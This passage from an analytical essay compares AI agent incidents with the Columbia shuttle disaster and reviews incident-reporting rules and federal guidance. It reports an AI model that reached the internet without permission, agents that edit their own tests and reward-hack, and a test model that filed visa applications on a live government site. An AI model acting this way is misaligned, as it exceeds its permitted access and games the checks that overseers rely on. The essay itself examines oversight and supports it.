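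Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* takes a more relaxed view, comparing the intrusion with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the early internet, in November 1988. The worm led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, and on this view people should expect such incidents and even welcome them. That is sensible as long as each incident leads to changes, but NASA also expected foam to hit the tiles and planned for it.

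### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers replace their models several times a year, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next. Frequent replacement also gives developers regular chances to fix a fault, and they measure the behavior again for each new system card. But a card usually compares a model with its predecessor. The tank's managers reasoned this way in October 2002, and a developer that asks only whether cheating has got worse could keep approving models that cheat.

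AI systems also run far more often than Shuttles flew. By the same arithmetic that let 112 flights rule out only a risk above 2.6 percent, 100,000 harmless runs would rule out a risk above 0.003 percent. NASA could never have flown enough to learn this much, but the result would apply only to the same model in the same conditions. Developers can learn as little about a breakout onto the internet from thousands of edited test files as NASA could about a block of foam hitting RCC from thousands of small tile pits.

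The greatest difference from the Columbia case is that many staff are alarmed, and so have not come to see the behavior as normal. The Board found no series of worried memos about foam. According to the Axios article, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting.

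Their alarm doesn't prove that the companies are safe from the same outcome. If employees and executives think the models are dangerous and the companies keep building them because their rivals do, the problem is closer to Perrow's account of power, or to a knowing gamble, than to normalization. The leaders of both companies have publicly warned of the dangers and continued the work. In NASA's terms, this resembles an accepted risk more than a claim that there is no safety issue.

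The pauses also need careful interpretation. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model accessed the internet without permission, and says it lost ground to competitors as a result of the pause. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now cite their own pauses when they ask for regulation. AI Central points out that OpenAI's commercial products kept running throughout its pause.

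The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't normalized breakouts, but weaker evidence that they haven't normalized ordinary cheating. Cheating is the more ambiguous danger, as foam was compared with the cracked flowliners. No company is known to have paused over reward hacking on tests alone.

### Rules for reporting incidents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said afterward that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It also put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

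On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which protects US infrastructure from cyberattacks, published voluntary joint guidance on such incidents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments used for testing models.

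NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

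These definitions give developers a standard they can be judged against, which they lacked before. By analogy, the foam loss on STS-112 would have counted as a near miss, whatever NASA's managers called it. The weak point is the word "significant." An agent that edits its own tests has plainly gone outside its task, but a developer could decide that this is too minor to count. The agencies recommend severity scores but have left a common scale for future work, so for now each company decides for itself what is significant.

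The agencies also recommend that developers:

- give agents only the access they need, and assume that they will often find and exploit weaknesses
- bring in independent auditors to assess controls and monitoring
- check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents
- notify affected outsiders, and share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* both mention another condition, that a company should start or resume a training run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Those leaders also answer for the release schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent authority to make such decisions at NASA because the program's managers also judged risk while answering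 for the schedule.

The Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance is written from the developer's side. It is addressed mainly to companies that train or test advanced agents, but none of the victims on his list was doing either when an agent reached it. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker causes by prompt injection, the danger Rehberger wrote about. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

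Binding rules have gaps too. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide what to report, when and how.

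*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 paper, proposes rules that would close some of these gaps. Before releasing a system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a form of safety case that sets out claims about why the system is safe enough, with the evidence for each. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could investigate the cause. By AI Central's dates, Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after it discovered the false tip.

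Suppose a developer had claimed in its safety case that test agents could not reach the internet. The first agent to reach it would have triggered a report, even if it did no harm, because it had disproved the claim. NASA needed something like this for foam. Under the specification, the tank was supposed to shed nothing dangerous, but when a piece of the ramp came off, no one was obliged to reconsider the weak heat shield that depended on that claim. However, the proposal covers public releases, and most of the 2026 incidents happened in training and testing before any release.

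OpenAI has since agreed to give outside evaluators access, as it and five other companies had promised in a voluntary White House accord in September. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. The evaluators can read source code and training data, and have deeper access than NASA's outside safety panel had. But OpenAI chose them, and it could end the arrangement without breaking a law.

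Both companies asked for legislation on 30 November. Amodei's proposals to Congress include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. His objection has some merit for firms that adapt small models to narrow uses, though safety advocates reply that people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing frontier AI development, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement.
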